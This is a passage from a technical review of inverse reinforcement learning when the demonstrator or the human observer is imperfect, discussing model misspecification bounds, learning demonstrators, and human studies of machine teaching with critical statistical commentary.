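The same effect appears in a driving simulation. A car has to merge into a lane with slower traffic, and the learner considers four candidates for the weight that the car's reward places on its target speed. The prior loss is $\log 4 = 1.386$. When the car planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four weights, and the loss was 1.383. The loss fell to 0.824 with a five-step horizon and to 0.690 with a three-step horizon. With a short horizon and a high enough weight on speed, the car left the road to overtake.

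These losses are almost exactly the values expected if the five-step planner separated one weight from the other three ($\tfrac{3}{4}\log 3 = 0.824$) and the three-step planner split them two and two ($\log 2 = 0.693$). The whole gain therefore seems to come from one visible difference in behaviour in a single traffic situation. Inference was also approximate. The simulated drivers were deterministic, so Chan and colleagues had to invent a noise model to obtain a likelihood.

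### When the learner doesn't know about the bias

In a second experiment, the learner assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ whatever the true bias was. This assumption increased the loss far more than the biases themselves had, and could leave the learner worse off than if it had kept its prior. In the gridworld, for example, a demonstrator who sees only four steps ahead may walk to a poor reward because a better one is out of sight. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

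Mutual information, $I$, also explains this result. A wrong model adds an expected KL divergence, $D$, to the correct posterior's loss of $H(\theta) - I$, so the learner does worse than its prior whenever $D$ exceeds $I$. $D$ has no upper limit, while $I$ cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, which is $\log 64 = 4.16$ in the random environments.

More data can therefore make the problem worse. Suppose a driver with $w = 1.5$ and $\beta = 1$ perceives only a third of the true closeness to other cars, and so behaves exactly like one with $w = 0.5$ and accurate perception. A learner that assumes accurate perception will typically favour 0.5 over 1.5 by about 100 to 1 after ten observations of scene 1, and by about 10,000 to 1 after twenty. If the learner cautiously assumes $\beta = 0.1$, the evidence against the true value builds up about seven times more slowly, but the learner then settles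 on $w = 0$, which is even further from the truth.

The model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, knowing the direction of the errors gave the learner much of the benefit. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour. A learner that assumed the wrong type of short-sightedness also did better, whether it assumed a fixed horizon when the person had a low discount factor or the reverse.

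### Can a small modelling error ruin the inference?

Hong and colleagues study how the error in the reward depends on the error in the demonstrator model, for learners that return the single most likely reward $\tilde\theta$. They measure the reward error by the squared distance $\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ and the model error by the KL divergence from the demonstrator's real policy to the assumed one.

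Their negative result is that, for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite dataset, there is a demonstrator arbitrarily close to the assumed model for whom the reward error is more than half its largest possible value. They construct this demonstrator by changing its behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset.

In their example, the person chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and earns $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, so low numbers are best when $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The person follows the Boltzmann model, except that when $\theta$ is below 0.001 they are a billion times more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around 1 than the model predicts. The learner sees the choice $a = 1$ and infers that $\theta$ is about 1, although $\theta$ is almost 0.

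The example requires a very unlucky dataset. If the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, the model error is only about 0.006, but the person then picks a number from that interval about once in 3,400 choices. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the log probability of each action, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant $c$. The expected error then satisfies

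$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{real policy} \,\|\, \text{assumed policy}),$$

where the divergence is an average over the states that the demonstrator visits. The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the divergence reduces the bound on the distance itself by only about 30 per cent.

The published proof has a gap. It discards a term as if it were a KL divergence and so could not be negative. However, this term compares the two policies under the inferred reward while averaging over actions chosen under the true one, so it can be negative. With unlimited data, a shorter argument works. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average of minus the log probability that the learner's model gives to the observed actions. Since $\tilde\theta$ minimises $L$, strong log-concavity implies

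$$\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le L(\theta^*) - L(\tilde\theta).$$

Under any model, $L$ is at least the entropy of the demonstrator's real choices, and $L(\theta^*)$ exceeds that entropy by exactly the KL divergence. This gives the bound, which requires only the learner's own model to be log-concave. An adversarial demonstrator can therefore badly mislead such a learner only through a limited, unrepresentative dataset.

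The constant $c$ can be very small, though. In scene 1, with $w$ between 0 and 2, the factor $2/c$ is about 4.8 for a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ and about 440 for one that assumes $\beta = 5$, so the guarantee is much weaker for a learner that assumes near-perfect behaviour. Log-concavity can also fail. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when $\theta$ is low or high, but not in between.

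They also bound the model error for particular biases, but these bounds are loose. If a person's discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.98, with five actions and rewards up to 3, the formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 1,200.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three gridworlds, the learner inferred the reward for reaching a goal from the behaviour of simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or undervalued the future. Small model errors led to small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the model error. The same was true in a spacecraft-landing game, where the learner inferred the landing pad's position from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still in training.

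To test with human data, Hong and colleagues pooled landings by ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's model was a mixture of a near-optimal pilot and the imitated human policy, and the reward error fell as the human share increased. This is reassuring, but increasing the human share moves the model straight towards the correct one, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model improves in some respects and stays wrong in others. Every experiment also had only one unknown reward parameter.

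### Misjudging the noise level

A learner may assume the right form of noise but the wrong amount. Bajgar and colleagues tested this with QVIRL, their variational method. They simulated experts at four values of $\beta$, from random to optimal behaviour, and ran QVIRL with each of the four as its assumed value. They compared the probabilities that the expert and the learner gave to the best action.

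With few demonstrations, QVIRL did best when it assumed a less reliable expert than the true one. The effect varied with the amount of data, but slightly underestimating $\beta$ generally did less harm than overestimating it. An exact learner with the correct prior could not lower its expected log loss by using a wrong $\beta$. The benefit of underestimating must therefore come from QVIRL's approximations, its prior, or the measure, which scores predicted actions rather than rewards.

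Underestimating $\beta$ can produce a larger error than overestimating it. Suppose a driver with $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ faces scene 1 very many times, and the learner picks the value of $w$ that best fits the frequency of cutting in. If the learner assumes $\beta = 2$, it infers $w = 0.75$. If it assumes $\beta = 0.5$, it infers $w = 0$, which is twice as far from the true value.

This distortion arises because the example fixes the weight on progress at 1. A learner that could also adjust that weight would scale both weights by the same factor and keep their ratio correct. Villin and colleagues apply this to experts whose rationality coefficient, $\beta_E$, differs from the $\beta$ the learner assumes. The learner converges to the rescaled reward parameters $(\beta_E/\beta)\,\theta$, and further demonstrations only make it more certain of them.

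An agent that simply maximises reward would lose nothing from the rescaling, but Villin and colleagues score policies by reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the scale affects how random the best policy is. No amount of data removes the resulting loss. They prove that it is at most proportional to $(\beta_E/\beta - 1)^2$, so the bound for a 50 per cent error is 25 times that for a 10 per cent error.

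However, their guarantee for the learned reward holds only when the rescaled and true rewards are extremely close. With the settings of their experiments (100 steps and $\beta = 20$), the distance between the two must be below about five millionths of the maximum length of the reward vector. The theorem therefore covers only tiny mismatches, and realistic ones may behave differently.

### Elimination with an allowance for mistakes

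One way to make the elimination learner work with imperfect demonstrators is to specify how far from optimal they can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator an allowance $\epsilon$. The learner keeps every reward under which each demonstrator's expected return falls short of the best possible by no more than their allowance. It does not need a model of how the demonstrators make mistakes.

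The three merging observations could come from three different drivers. One cuts in during scene 1, one merges behind in scene 2, and one merges behind in scene 1. With an allowance of 1, the learner discards $w = 0$ and $w = 2$ and keeps 0.5 and 1.5, so it retains the true value despite the mistake. With an allowance of 0.9 it discards every value, and with an allowance of 2 it discards none. The method therefore requires choosing $\epsilon$ instead of $\beta$.

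If every allowance is large enough to keep the true reward, extra demonstrators can only shrink the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes the optimal policy close to optimal for every remaining reward. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to optimal and the allowances are small. The second is that each seriously wrong reward is incompatible with at least one demonstrator's behaviour, which doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal.

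They tested both cases on a grid of 400 cells with 20 portals as shortcuts. In one case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in the other, each knew a single, different portal. They used maximum entropy IRL for comparison. The scores give the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
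| Increasingly skilled | Allowances | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | Allowances | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL learned almost nothing from the twenty specialists, because it treats frequent behaviour as a sign of high reward and most of the specialists walked past any given portal. Their ignorance is systematic, so a model that treats their errors as random noise is misspecified.

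The comparison also gave the allowance method some advantages. Among the rewards that survive, it picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy, and the maximum entropy method didn't have that baseline. Kim and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 1 for all demonstrators, and a better value might have helped the maximum entropy method.

They obtained a similar result with a small language model that learned to score sequences of arithmetic tool calls. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. The learned score was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

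In practice, we may not know how suboptimal a demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous allowance for suboptimality and tightening it while checking performance on separate data. This is reasonable for building a working system, but it could rule out the true reward.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

All the models so far assume that the demonstrator's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a recommendation system for a viewer who is still finding out which films they like. The viewer's early choices are partly experiments, and a system that treats them as settled preferences will misread them.

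They first assume only that the viewer has no regret in the long run, meaning that the average reward lost per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. An observer can then learn what is best for the viewer by predicting that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. The observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the bound on the viewer's total loss.

But no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards. A viewer who soon settles on thrillers may behave the same way whether comedies are slightly worse or much worse. Inference from perfect demonstrators has the same limitation, and watching the viewer learn doesn't necessarily remove it.

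The observer can infer more if the viewer makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to the true rewards. An observer who knows $\beta$ can count how often the viewer picks each option and convert the frequencies into rewards, up to a constant. Early choices distort the counts, but they matter less as more choices are observed. For instance, if the viewer's accumulated estimation error grows like the square root of the number of choices, the average error after 10,000 choices is about 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove guarantees for this strategy for a single repeated choice and for environments with many states.

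The observer again needs to know the exact form of the noise. The work is theoretical, and people who are learning may also have biases that don't fade with experience.

### Exact computation or a better model?

Whether an exact calculation under a wrong model beats a rough one under a better model often depends on the amount of data.

Suppose all drivers have $\beta = 1$ and perceive a third of the true closeness, and the four values of $w$ are equally likely. The first learner assumes accurate perception and computes its posterior exactly. The second knows that drivers underestimate closeness but believes they perceive half of it. The third learner shares that belief and also computes badly, returning an equal blend of its posterior and the prior. The table gives their expected log losses after repeated looks at scene 1.

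| Learner | After 1 look | After 10 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, knows drivers perceive a third | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| Exact, assumes they perceive half | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Blended with the prior, assumes half | 1.37 | 1.26 |
| Keeps the prior | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Exact, assumes accurate perception | 1.53 | 3.88 |

After one look, the choice of model makes a modest difference. After ten, the exact learner that ignores the bias does far worse than the rough learner with an imperfect model of it. The exact learner's loss keeps growing because each look adds evidence for the wrong value. Blending adds at most $\log 2 = 0.69$ to the loss of the posterior it starts from. Here it slightly reduces the loss, as it did for the learner that assumed too high a $\beta$.

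Approximations that make a learner overconfident have no such limit, as AVRIL's results in Bajgar and colleagues' grid tests illustrate. A rough method with a better demonstrator model is therefore safer mainly when its errors make it too cautious and there are enough demonstrations for an exact learner to become confident in the wrong reward.

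## Experiments with people as learners

In the simulations above, the demonstrator made the mistakes, but when a self-driving car demonstrates, most of the error comes from the people watching. Huang and colleagues asked whether such a car teaches better when it chooses examples for an error-prone observer than when it chooses them for the elimination learner. Participants watched a simulated car in a few traffic scenes and then predicted how it would drive in others.

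### Five approximate learners

Each model of the observer compares the trajectory that the car took, $\xi$, with $\xi_\theta$, the best trajectory under a candidate $\theta$. The elimination learner discards $\theta$ if $\xi$ earns even slightly less than $\xi_\theta$. The approximate learners allow for some distance $d$ between the two. A learner with a deterministic effect applies a tolerance $\tau$:

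$$P(\xi \mid \theta) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(\xi_\theta, \xi) \le \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A learner with a probabilistic effect multiplies the candidate's probability by $e^{-\lambda d(\xi_\theta, \xi)}$ instead, which makes the candidate less likely without ruling it out. Huang and colleagues combined these two effects with three measures of distance.

| Distance | How it is measured | Observer it describes |
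|---|---|---|
| Reward | $\theta^\top\phi(\xi_\theta) - \theta^\top\phi(\xi)$ | Has trouble comparing total rewards |
| Euclidean | Average gap between the car's positions at each moment | Cannot tell similar-looking trajectories apart |
| Strategy | Zero for the same strategy, infinite otherwise | Notices only whether the car merges in front or behind, for example |

With the strategy distance, both effects give the same learner, so there are five different models instead of six. The elimination learner is the deterministic reward model with $\tau = 0$. With a larger $\tau$, that model follows the rule Kim and colleagues use for imperfect demonstrators, but here $\tau$ allows for an imprecise observer instead.

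In scene 1 of the merging example, where the car cuts in, the reward distance is 0 for $w = 0$ and $w = 0.5$, 1 for $w = 1.5$, and 2 for $w = 2$. A deterministic learner with $\tau = 1$ therefore keeps $w = 1.5$. A strategy learner discards both $w = 1.5$ and $w = 2$, because a car with either value would have merged behind. The elimination learner does the same, but only because the example has two possible trajectories. In a realistic simulator, a car with $w = 0.5$ would leave slightly more room when cutting in than a car with $w = 0$. The elimination learner would discard $w = 0$ because of that difference. A strategy learner would ignore the difference, and so would a Euclidean learner if it were within its tolerance.

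Huang and colleagues chose $\tau$ and $\lambda$ without fitting them to human data. For each model they tried powers of ten from $10^{-5}$ to $10^5$ and kept the value that made the teacher show the largest number of distinct examples, provided that the probability of the true reward rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. This tuning is therefore part of the reason the approximate models need several examples.

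### Teaching simulated learners

The car drives on a three-lane road with one other vehicle. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, gives the breakdown of the 21,216 possible scenes. In two thirds of them, the car can reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle. The rest are of three types, each with two possible strategies:

- **Merging** (3,536 scenes): the car merges in front of the other vehicle or behind it.
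- **Braking** (1,768 scenes): the car follows a vehicle ahead or changes lanes to pass it.
- **Tailgating** (1,768 scenes): the car speeds up or changes lanes to get away from a vehicle behind.

The reward's five features measure closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning and distance from the goal. The true weights describe a car that is not especially cautious about keeping its distance. The learner starts with 1,000 equally likely candidates.

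For each learner model, the teacher repeatedly adds the scene that most increases the probability of the true reward. It stops after ten scenes, or earlier if no further scene helps. For the elimination learner, it picks just one scene, in which every wrong candidate reward would produce a trajectory at least slightly different from the car's.

Huang and colleagues then showed each sequence of examples to simulated learners of every type. The elimination learner became certain of the true reward after every sequence, even a random one. But in Brown and Niekum's grid worlds, the choice of demonstrations mattered a great deal to a nearly exact learner. This is probably because many rewards in a grid lead to the same moves, whereas any change in the weights can slightly alter a car's path, and a learner with perfect perception can use all of those differences.

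The approximate learners learned very little from the random sequence. Each did best with the examples chosen for it, as intended. The examples chosen for Euclidean learners also worked well for most of the other learners.

### Teaching people to predict the car

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them among six groups, one for each approximate model and one for exact inference. At the end they asked participants what the car's two possible goals had been and excluded the 30 who answered incorrectly, leaving 161.

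People cannot easily write down reward weights, so the test measured their predictions instead. In each of six new scenes, participants saw four trajectories, picked the one that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence in each trajectory from 1 to 7. The test had one scene for each strategy in merging, braking and tailgating. Each scene's score was the participant's confidence, counted as positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. Being right half the time with constant confidence gives an average score of zero, and guessing at random with a confidence of 4 gives an average of $-2$.

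The group that saw examples chosen for the deterministic Euclidean learner scored highest, significantly above the exact-inference group ($p = 0.025$), but most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The type of distance had a marginal effect ($p = 0.07$), with Euclidean distance best and reward distance worst. Whether the learner was deterministic or probabilistic made no clear difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that people compare a trajectory with what they would expect under a given reward, instead of comparing total rewards, and that they notice differences within a strategy, such as how much room the car leaves.

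Another 33 people saw eight random scenes, and 28 of them passed the attention check. This group represents passengers who learn only from the traffic the car happens to meet. Examples chosen for the best approximate model did better than random ones, but not significantly ($p = 0.23$), and examples chosen for exact inference seemed to do worse.

The random sequence may not have been typical. To avoid an unusual draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much they would teach the elimination learner, and used the median one. But that sequence made the elimination learner certain of the true reward, so at least half of the sequences must have tied for first. The ranking therefore could not identify a sequence of average difficulty for people.

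### Coverage of strategies

People did well on test scenes if they had seen the car use the correct strategy. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, people who had only seen the car merge in front tended to expect it to always do so.

Huang and colleagues turned this into a count of "helpful" examples. If the examples include a strategy, its count is the number of times it appears. If they don't, its count is minus the number of times the opposite strategy appears. For example, after two examples of merging in front and none of merging behind, the count is 2 for merging in front and $-2$ for merging behind. This count correlated strongly with performance (0.83), whereas the total number of examples had almost no correlation (0.03).

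The correlation of 0.83 is between averages for groups of people, which usually correlate more strongly than individual scores do. Huang and colleagues also defined helpful examples after noticing the pattern in the same data. *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, an earlier workshop abstract by Huang, Held and colleagues, had already reported that coverage was important, but it is not independent confirmation.

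The pattern is hard to explain with any of the five learner models. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may copy behaviour directly, use additional features, or first predict the strategy and then the details. Another possibility is that people expect a teacher to show them the exceptions. A learner who expects this and sees the car merge in front twice could reasonably conclude that it never merges behind, because a helpful teacher would have shown a case where it did.

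The researchers then changed the teacher so that, once further examples would barely raise the probability of the true reward, it adds examples of any missing strategies. They tested this teacher with new participants, along with a random sequence containing one scene for each of the eight strategy classes (the six above and two for scenes without interaction). They recruited 63 people and kept 53.

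| Comparison | $p$ |
|---|---|
| Best approximate model vs exact inference | 0.025 |
| Best approximate model vs random scenes | 0.23 |
| Best approximate model with coverage vs random scenes | 0.049 |
| Random scenes with coverage vs random scenes | 0.159 |

### How strong is the evidence?

Huang and colleagues had predicted that allowing for approximate inference would help, but not which model would work. They picked the best of five groups after seeing the results, and the best of five tends to look good partly by chance. A simple correction for five comparisons multiplies the $p$-value of 0.025 by five, giving 0.125. This may be too strict, since the simulations had already favoured the two Euclidean models. Correcting for only those two gives 0.05, which is borderline.

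The comparison with exact inference is also confounded. The exact-inference group saw one example, so it saw at most one of the six strategies tested. Its poor performance might be due to imprecise perception, as the theory suggests, or to seeing too few strategies. The near-zero correlation between the number of examples and performance does not rule out the second explanation, because the groups also differed in which examples they saw.

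The case for coverage is weaker than the table suggests. Adding coverage made the difference from random scenes significant ($p = 0.049$, compared with $0.23$ without it), but that doesn't show that the versions with and without coverage differ from each other. The relevant test is the overall effect of coverage, which Huang and colleagues report as $F(1,107) = 1.82$ with $p = 0.07$, but that value of $F$ corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.18. If 1.82 is a $t$ statistic, $p = 0.07$ is correct, but the effect still isn't significant at the usual level. Huang repeats the same figures in 2019. The groups with and without coverage also took part in separate experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to them.

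The test of distance measures has a smaller anomaly. Its error term should have roughly as many degrees of freedom as participants minus groups, but it has 163, and only 161 people remained in the study. The analysis may have counted the strategy group twice, once as deterministic and once as probabilistic.

The study therefore gives tentative evidence that a teacher should take into account what people can see. It also suggests a plausible hypothesis that people need to see every strategy.

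### A model for teachers and a bound on learners

These results are consistent with the theorem that no learner has a lower expected log loss than the exact posterior, because the theorem compares learners who receive the same demonstrations, and Huang and colleagues gave different demonstrations to different groups of people. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the elimination learner's log loss starts at $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ and falls to zero after any of the sequences. Log loss can't be negative, so no participant could have finished with a lower one. The experiment does, however, call into question the use of the elimination learner as a model of the student when choosing examples.

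The data also don't show how far people fall short of the bound. Measuring this would require people's probabilities for the candidate rewards, but the participants rated trajectories, and their ratings need not behave like probabilities. Participants had their own expectations about how cars drive, whereas the exact learner started with a uniform prior. A participant who chose the wrong trajectory might also have inferred the reward correctly but failed to work out what the car would do.

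### Do the most informative demonstrations help people?

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested people on demonstrations from SCOT, the set-cover method for teaching an IRL learner. They used three small grid games. In one, a robot delivers a package and avoids mud if the detour is short enough. In another, it chooses between two goals, and in the third, it decides whether to fetch a skateboard that reduces the penalty for moving. Abstract shapes replaced the mud and other objects so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants knew which features mattered but had to infer their weights from videos.

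The first study had 54 participants in three groups. One group saw two or three SCOT demonstrations per game. The other two groups saw the same number of demonstrations with medium or low information, meaning that more reward weights were consistent with the robot's behaviour. Everyone then drew the best route in six new layouts of each game. The SCOT group found the best route 61 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for medium information and 67 per cent for low. The differences were not significant ($p = 0.30$), though 18 people per group may be too few to detect a modest effect in either direction. People also gave lower ratings for informativeness to demonstrations that contained more information for an IRL learner.

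A second study with 108 participants used five demonstrations per game, always including the SCOT ones. An exact learner would have ended with the same knowledge in every group, but people solved 45 per cent of the hardest tests when consecutive layouts looked alike and contained little clutter, compared with 31 per cent when the layouts were dissimilar and cluttered ($p < 0.001$). The difference in layouts had no significant effect on easier tests or overall.

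Lee and colleagues had also expected people to learn best from demonstrations that became gradually more informative. Overall, people did no better with this order than with the reverse order or with only highly informative demonstrations. On the hardest tests, people who saw only highly informative demonstrations did best, getting 46 per cent correct, compared with 34 per cent for those who saw the gradual order. This may be because those demonstrations resembled the hardest tests, which would help people who were copying behaviour instead of inferring weights.

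The geometry of exact inference was much better at predicting which tests people would find hard. If many weights lead to the same best route, a rough idea of the weights is enough to find it. Across both studies, people solved 89 per cent of the tests with the largest sets of suitable weights, 68 per cent of those in the middle and 36 per cent of those with the smallest sets. The hardest tests often require exact arithmetic as well, because the best route is only slightly better than the next. Some people might therefore have failed them even if they had known the weights, and neither study included a group that knew them.

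### Examples that contradict expectations

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three researchers, changes the learner model. SCOT measures information by comparing the robot's route with alternatives that change one action and then follow the robot's own policy. A person is more likely to compare the robot's route with the one they expected, and the two may differ from the start.

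Suppose the robot's reward function penalises crossing a patch of mud as much as taking three steps. After seeing the robot take a two-step detour, a person knows that mud is penalised, but not how heavily, and might also expect a four-step detour. Seeing the robot cross the mud rather than take a four-step detour would correct that belief. The new method samples reward weights that the person might still believe, computes the route each predicts, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most remaining weights. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* also criticises the study by Huang and colleagues for sampling the candidate rewards only once, so the results may depend on which candidates that sample contained.

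The new method had no overall effect ($p = 0.49$) in a study with 216 participants, four of whom the researchers excluded as outliers. It raised how often people found the best route on hard tests from 37 to 44 per cent ($p = 0.048$), but reduced performance on easy tests from 90 to 83 per cent ($p = 0.002$). People also found the lessons more demanding and rewatched the demonstrations more often. An exact learner would have gained the same information from both methods, because both left the same range of possible weights.

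The new method lowered scores on easy tests mainly when its lessons introduced all the features at once. People solved 75 per cent of the easy tests after those lessons and 91 per cent when the new method introduced features gradually, about as many as with the older method. Surprising examples may therefore be less confusing if each involves only a few features. But introducing features gradually had no significant effect across the whole study, so this explanation needs a separate test.

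### Learning from a robot's mistakes

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, borrows a technique from mathematics teaching, where pupils who explain and correct wrong answers sometimes remember a topic better later. In the study, people watched correct demonstrations of a delivery robot and a skateboarding robot, then answered practice questions with feedback. One group only predicted the robot's route. A second also explained its predictions. A third saw an incorrect route, explained the mistake, and then gave and explained a corrected route. The incorrect routes came from common mistakes in an earlier study.

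All three groups had the same lessons, which Narayan took from earlier work that used a softened version of elimination. The teacher in that work represents a person's possible beliefs as many sampled sets of weights. A demonstration leaves the sets that agree with it equally probable. The others become exponentially less probable the further they are from agreeing, but the teacher never discards them completely, so it can allow for someone who misunderstood an example.

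Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. None of the study's six hypotheses received significant support. The groups did not differ significantly in correct predictions on the first test ($p = 0.53$) or the second ($p = 0.87$). Between the tests, average performance rose in the two groups that gave explanations and fell in the other, but this difference wasn't significant either ($p = 0.59$). Narayan nevertheless says these trends suggest better retention. Five of the 13 people in the group that only explained its predictions did not return, so its average on the second test comes from eight people. Narayan estimates that a larger study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

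### Different people learn differently

Participants' written explanations are some of the most direct evidence on whether people infer rewards. Narayan collected 363 explanations from the 25 people in the two groups that had to give them. The most common kind discussed the costs and benefits of features, which an IRL learner would infer. Fifteen people gave mainly this kind of explanation, and they generally predicted the robots better than the others did. Two mainly imitated the demonstrations, and one of them wrote, "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously". The other eight mostly restated the task, described how confident they felt or gave explanations that fitted no category.

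Lee and colleagues found a similar mixture in optional comments from their participants, and some people changed approach between games. Reasoning about rewards was more common in the study with five demonstrations than in the one with two or three. But the instructions in the five-demonstration study told participants that features determined the score, which may have encouraged them to think about weights. Narayan's IRL-like learners performed better, but their way of thinking may not have been the cause, since people who were better at the task may also have been better at explaining it.

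If people learn differently, a single learner model will fit some of them poorly. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that a robot should infer how each person learns while it is teaching them. They note that Huang and colleagues instead looked for one model that worked best for everybody.

In their example, a robot arm reaches for either a plate or a cup, and an observer has to guess which. Half of the observers learn best from an exaggerated movement and half from a direct one. Given the correct goal, the first type assigns a probability of 0.1 to a direct movement, 0.3 to a slightly exaggerated one and 0.45 to a fully exaggerated one. The second type assigns 0.35, 0.2 and 0.15. If each observer spreads the remaining probability evenly over the three movements towards the other object, and both goals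 are equally likely beforehand, observers give the correct goal an average probability of 0.76 after a slightly exaggerated movement, 0.75 after a fully exaggerated one and 0.72 after a direct one. A robot that knew each observer's type could choose the best movement for that person and raise the average to 0.84.

The robot is not told the observer's type, so it begins with the compromise. It then compares the observer's new belief with what each type would have believed, and updates its estimate of the type. Across 100,000 simulated observers, this robot taught about as well after five movements as one given every observer's type from the start, even when it began with wrong estimates of how common the types were.

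These results depend on favourable assumptions. The observers were simulated Bayesian learners of exactly the two types that the robot considered, and the robot could see their full beliefs after every movement. With a person, the robot would have to estimate those beliefs from test answers or behaviour. The participants who changed approach between games would violate the assumption that each person's way of learning stays the same. Losey and O'Malley suggest handling such changes by giving older observations less weight.

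## Experiments with people as teachers

Researchers can use the exact learner to compute which demonstrations would best teach a machine a task, then compare them with the ones people give. People's demonstrations depart from this standard partly through random error and partly because people attend to some features of a task and neglect others. People may also act suboptimally on purpose in order to teach. Each of these departures needs a different demonstrator model.

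### Choosing which example to give

Cakmak and Lopes tested 80 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, as teachers on the four navigation tasks they had used for their teaching algorithm. Ten people were assigned to each combination of task and instructions. When a participant clicked on a square, the program drew the optimal path from there. Participants therefore couldn't make mistakes in carrying out a demonstration, and the experiment measured only how well they chose their examples. Participants gave one demonstration in tasks 1 and 2, and as few as they thought necessary in tasks 3 and 4. Each earned 25 cents, with a $4 prize for the best teacher.

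The "natural" teachers knew only that they should choose the most informative paths. The "guided" teachers also received advice based on the algorithm. They were told to choose paths that show every type of terrain and pass a point where several routes are reasonable, and that a path teaches little if the alternatives are obviously bad.

| Task | Optimal teachers, natural | Optimal teachers, guided | Volume left, natural | Volume left, guided | Volume left, algorithm |
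|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 2: dark terrain costs ten times more | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| 3: two equal goals | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| 4: one goal worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

The volume is the average fraction of possible reward weights that remained after the lesson. Only 5 of the 40 natural teachers gave an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of the 40 guided ones. Fisher's exact test on these totals gives a $p$-value of about 0.005, so the advice probably helped. The evidence for individual tasks is weaker. Cakmak and Lopes write that the reduction in volume was significant only in task 3, but their test statistics show that the significant result was in task 2.

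The averages for task 2 seem to combine two very different outcomes. Four guided teachers found the best starting square, which leaves almost no volume. The group's mean of 0.30 and standard deviation of 0.25 would be expected if each of the other six left about half the volume. Three of those six started nearby, and their paths passed the crucial junction. Cakmak and Lopes call these three demonstrations relatively informative, but by this measure they can hardly have taught more than the other three.

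Common mistakes included choosing the longest path, starting very close to the goal and giving too few demonstrations. Some natural teachers worked out the principle themselves, including one who wrote, "I tried to involve as many crossroads as possible".

### Showing and doing

People can also teach by changing the path itself, which this program didn't allow. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues model such a teacher in three steps. Someone who is just doing the task follows the Boltzmann model. A literal observer applies Bayes' rule to that behaviour and reaches a posterior $P_{\text{obs}}(\theta \mid \xi)$. The teacher anticipates this and favours trajectories that would give the true reward a high posterior probability:

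$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(\theta \mid \xi)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\xi'} P_{\text{obs}}(\theta \mid \xi')^{\alpha}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher settles on the most informative trajectory.

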